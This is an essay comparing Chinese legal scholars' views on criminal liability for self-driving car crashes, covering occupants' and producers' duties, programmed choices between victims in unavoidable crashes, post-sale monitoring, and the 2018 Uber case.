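Suppose a fully self-driving car leaves the factory with software that brakes in good time at crossings. After a year among impatient drivers, it has learned to brake later, and it kills a pedestrian. The only person in the car had entered a destination.

Pi would acquit the occupant. Entering a destination breaks no traffic rule, and the occupant neither controls the car nor can foresee when an emergency will arise. Failing to inspect the car beforehand would not make the occupant guilty either. In an ordinary car, inspection is part of driving, and skipping it becomes dangerous when the same person then drives off. Pi argues that if a missed check were enough by itself, careless bus mechanics would also be guilty of causing traffic accidents.

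Wei attributes to Pi's 2022 article (p. 57) the view that the user's conduct does not cause the accident, and disagrees. Wei argues that the occupant and the producer both contributed, because the pedestrian would not have died if the occupant had not started the car and chosen where it went. Wei would still acquit most occupants, because they may rely on the producer's promise that the car obeys traffic law. But an owner who knew that the car might break traffic law and set off anyway could be guilty.

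Pi would not convict the producer of either existing offence, since the producer did not drive the car and may have broken no safety standard in building it. Pi also sees a problem with causation, because if the producer cannot control what the car learns after delivery, that learning comes between the manufacture and the death. Pi concludes that the producer should not answer for what the car taught itself or learned from others.

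This is compatible with whole-process responsibility only if the law excuses the producer for building the car but punishes it for failing to supervise what the car learns. Under Pi's rule, a prosecutor would therefore examine the year after the sale. If the company's data showed its cars braking later and later, and it did nothing, the case against it would be strong. Even without such data, the change in braking would suggest that the company had not kept the software closed.

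But a company can fail in its duty without refusing to perform it. If its engineers monitored the cars conscientiously but missed a gradual change, Pi's offence would probably not apply, and nobody would be convicted. Pi also describes the threshold in two ways, as "serious circumstances" and as "serious consequences". If serious circumstances are enough, a company could be guilty before anyone is hurt.

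The result changes if a person in the driver's seat had a legal duty to take over. Pi would convict that person of causing a traffic accident if they could have prevented the death and failed to act, but would not punish someone who tried and could not avoid the crash. The producer would keep its own duty. Pi compares taking over to grabbing the reins from a coachman who is about to faint. When Pi wrote, Chinese traffic law contained no duty to take over. China's Ministry of Public Security had proposed one in Article 155 of a draft revision, but the article did not pass. Pi opposed such a duty because it would shift the producer's liability to people who were losing the habit of driving.

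Zhou Mingchuan (2025), in *论自动驾驶汽车使用者的刑事责任*, an article on the criminal liability of users of self-driving cars, finds Pi's position on users too absolute. Zhou Mingchuan argues that a user who sees a child run into the road, and sees that the car shows no sign of braking, must brake by hand or by remote control. A user who instead lets the car hit the child commits intentional homicide. Because this rule could reward people who never look at the road, Zhou Mingchuan wants the law to require every user to watch it closely.

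Zhou Mingchuan would require passengers in self-driving cars to keep watch, which would give them back much of a driver's work. Zhou praises these cars for letting children, old people, disabled people and drunk people travel, but some of them could not keep watch. Zhou would judge people without a licence less strictly, but they would still have to watch.

### Programming a choice between victims

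Sometimes a crash is unavoidable and the software can only affect who gets hurt. Pi thinks a car cannot learn to handle such emergencies, because any one car encounters very few of them and learning by crashing would kill people. The producer has to write the rules in advance. This makes the link between the producer and the death much clearer than when a car brakes late, so lawyers have looked for a defence.

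One candidate is necessity, which can excuse or justify harming someone when there is no other way to avert a present danger. Pi discusses a version by the German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend, who starts from what the law would allow a human driver to do. In Weigend's version, the car should save the larger number of people. If it must choose between equal groups outside the car, it should choose at random. If the numbers inside and outside the car are equal, the occupants may protect themselves.

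Pi replies that a programmer at a desk faces no present danger, and that the company makes its choice calmly, with its profits and legal risks in mind. Weigend accepts that a driver's situation differs from a producer's, since the driver sees the people in front of the car while the producer distributes chances of survival among people it will never meet. But Weigend would still grant the producer an excuse that is not in the statute, and Pi does not think a court could acquit on that basis. Pi also doubts that a car could reliably count the people at risk, or judge how badly each would be hurt, at an acceptable cost.

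The other candidate is permitted risk. Pi argues that this doctrine limits liability for negligence, whereas a company that programs a car to hit one person rather than another has acted deliberately. Pi also thinks the doctrine depends on whether a particular person could have avoided a particular harm, so it cannot excuse a whole technology in advance. Some scholars would excuse the programming if society accepts the risk, but Pi knows of no earlier industry that escaped liability this way.

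The argument from deliberateness is strongest against a company that protects its customers at the expense of everyone else. It is weaker against a company that programs its cars simply to brake as hard as they can, because that company, though it also chose a rule knowing that people would die under it, did not choose who would die.

Wei accepts permitted risk for producers that have met the relevant standards, except when their cars are worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. Wei cites research in which pedestrian-detection systems had a 5% lower detection rate for people with darker skin. Wei thinks the law should generally keep cars with such a bias off the road, even if the producer has done all it can to reduce it.

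Pi wants the state to set the rules for emergencies and proposes two:

- The car must not direct danger at the public. If its occupants are in danger, it may not swerve onto the pavement or into oncoming traffic to save them.
- The car must not actively choose to sacrifice the public. If either the occupants or the public must be hurt, it may not choose the public. If people or vehicles are in every lane, it must not choose between them, but should slow down and stop in its own lane as safely as it can.

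The number of people at risk does not matter under these rules, so a car heading for five people would not be allowed to swerve and kill one. The occupants bear more of the danger, which Pi hopes will push producers to make the whole car safer. A producer that follows the standard makes the car lawfully, but still has duties after the sale. People would still divide up chances of survival in advance under Pi's scheme, but the state would do it instead of a company that wants to please its customers.

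Cai Mengjian reaches a similar result in *碰撞困境中自动驾驶的刑事正当化理论剖析* (2022), on justifying what self-driving cars do in such dilemmas, but uses the theory of necessity that Pi rejects. Cai holds that necessity cannot justify killing an innocent road user and that the car's side must bear the danger. But necessity could, in Cai's view, justify killing someone outside the car who caused the emergency. Pi's rules contain no such exception, so they would protect a pedestrian who ran into the road without looking.

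### How much a producer can control

Two common objections to a duty like Pi's are that it is too vague and that it would slow down a useful technology. Pi answers that whoever has the power to control a risk should be liable for the harm it causes, and that a car's producer can intervene while it is moving more directly than even a government department can.

Zhou Mingchuan denies that producers have this much control. A producer can foresee that some of its cars will crash, but not that a particular car will hit a particular child. It also cannot watch every car closely. Zhou Mingchuan would therefore hold producers to a legal limit on accident rates and treat the remaining deaths as permitted risk.

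Huang, by contrast, thinks a producer can monitor all its systems over a wireless link and discover a fault as soon as it appears. This is more plausible for a pattern across many cars than for a single collision. Software could detect that cars were braking later than before, which might have saved the pedestrian in the example, but a remote operator would rarely have time to prevent a particular crash.

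The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows how little time a person may have to react. According to Zhou Mingchuan, the system recognised the woman and the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to delay emergency braking by a second to guard against false alarms, and it warned the test driver with 0.2 seconds left. The prosecutor mainly blamed the driver, who had been watching a show on a phone. No dispatcher could have acted on that warning either. But the one-second delay was a design choice, so reviewing the software beforehand might have helped.

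A producer's power to control a car depends partly on how it builds the car. If liability depended only on the control a producer already had, it could reduce its liability by selling cars it could not control after the sale. The duty Pi describes avoids this by requiring producers to monitor their cars.

The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. Pi demands clearly defined duties but does not say how often a producer must check its cars or what counts as serious danger. Pi would leave some of these details to safety standards and the review body.

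Chinese law already punishes internet service providers that refuse to perform their duty to manage network security, and this offence could serve as a model. Yu thinks it has pushed providers to improve their internal controls. It applies only if a provider has refused a regulator's order to correct the problem. If legislators added the same condition to Pi's offence, a carmaker would know what it had to do to avoid prosecution, but courts could punish it only for problems that a regulator had already noticed.

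Pi admits that strict safety standards would delay self-driving cars, and wants each party's duties to match its connection to the risk and its ability to control it. Wei responds to the concern about delay more bluntly, arguing that any industry could escape punishment by claiming that prosecution holds back progress. Neither gives evidence of how much criminal liability would delay the cars.

### Reaching the producer by other routes

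Yu, Huang and Zhou Guangquan would also make companies control the risks of AI, but they do not propose Pi's new offence.

Yu relies on criminal compliance programmes, the internal rules by which a company tries to prevent crime. An AI company would check its training data for errors and bias, test its algorithms, keep records and correct faults after release. Senior managers would be responsible for the programme, independent staff would run it, and employees could report problems anonymously. A company that had really carried out such a programme could receive a lighter punishment or none. If the company was not at fault but the employees responsible had ignored the programme, Yu would prosecute them.

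A compliance programme can reduce liability only for an offence that already exists, so it could complement Pi's proposal but not replace it. Yu also limits the programme to what people can control and explain. If nobody could have explained how the car in the example was changing, its late braking might fall outside the programme.

Huang comes closest to Pi's result under existing law. A producer can be liable for the product offence and also for failing to act once the car is in use, because it still controls the system through its server. Like any manufacturer, it must warn users and recall defective products, but it must also disable a dangerous system remotely and repair it if possible. Huang also requires updates when technology improves, even if no one has found a defect.

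If the company in the example discovered the late braking and left the self-driving system running, Huang would hold it liable for the additional harm. It would not be liable for harm done while nobody could have discovered the defect, or for harm caused by a user who tampered with the software or bypassed a remote block after a warning. It might be liable for a hacker's attack if it had neglected security.

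Huang also proposes a way to prove causation when nobody can see how an algorithm reached its decision. It comes from Japanese cases about pollution and unsafe food, where courts could accept a very high probability that a substance had caused an illness even if science could not explain how. A court could likewise accept that a defect caused a crash if the defect was very likely to produce that kind of crash. Huang discusses the general form of liability for omissions but does not say which offence a prosecutor would charge when a producer failed to act.

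Zhou Guangquan starts from negligence and holds that people who design or make AI must gather information about its risks and build in measures against them, using a plan that is reasonable given the technology of the time. To limit punishment, Zhou keeps permitted risk and the reliance principle, which lets people trust others to follow the rules.

In the example, a court would ask whether the company had considered that its cars might learn bad habits and had set sensible limits on their learning. A careless company could be guilty without having refused to do anything, so a negligence charge would cover some cases that Pi's offence would miss. But under the view Huang reports as dominant, Chinese law does not hold the company itself liable for negligence, so prosecutors would have to charge individuals.

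Wei would use the existing negligence offences and requires less foresight than Zhou Guangquan does. Wei cites a hotel fire that killed 32 people after a guest smoked in bed. The hotel had no sprinklers or fire curtains, and its representative did not need to foresee how the fire would start. By the same reasoning, a carmaker need not foresee exactly how its software will fail. However, Wei assumes that the car follows its installed program, so the argument does not directly cover a car that has changed by learning.

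Pi rejects theories of negligence that rest on a feeling of unease, because they would punish producers for almost any accident. But Pi gives less attention to the middle position that Zhou Guangquan later took. If courts adopted that position, there would be less need for a new offence.

### Who has taken up the proposal

The only known citation of pages 164–165 is Pi's own. Neither of Yu's two citations of the 2018 article concerns the offence. Huang does not cite Pi, and the abstract of Zhou Guangquan's article does not mention Pi. Wei and Zhou Mingchuan cite only the 2022 article. Zhou Mingchuan disputes its position on users and also cites it for the point that traffic law was written for ordinary cars and human drivers.

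Zhou Mingchuan explains that German law requires a self-driving car's "technical supervisor" to respond when the car proposes a different manoeuvre. This resembles the remote intervention that is part of Pi's duty, but the German rule places the duty on the supervisor and does not make a producer criminally liable for refusing to manage its cars.
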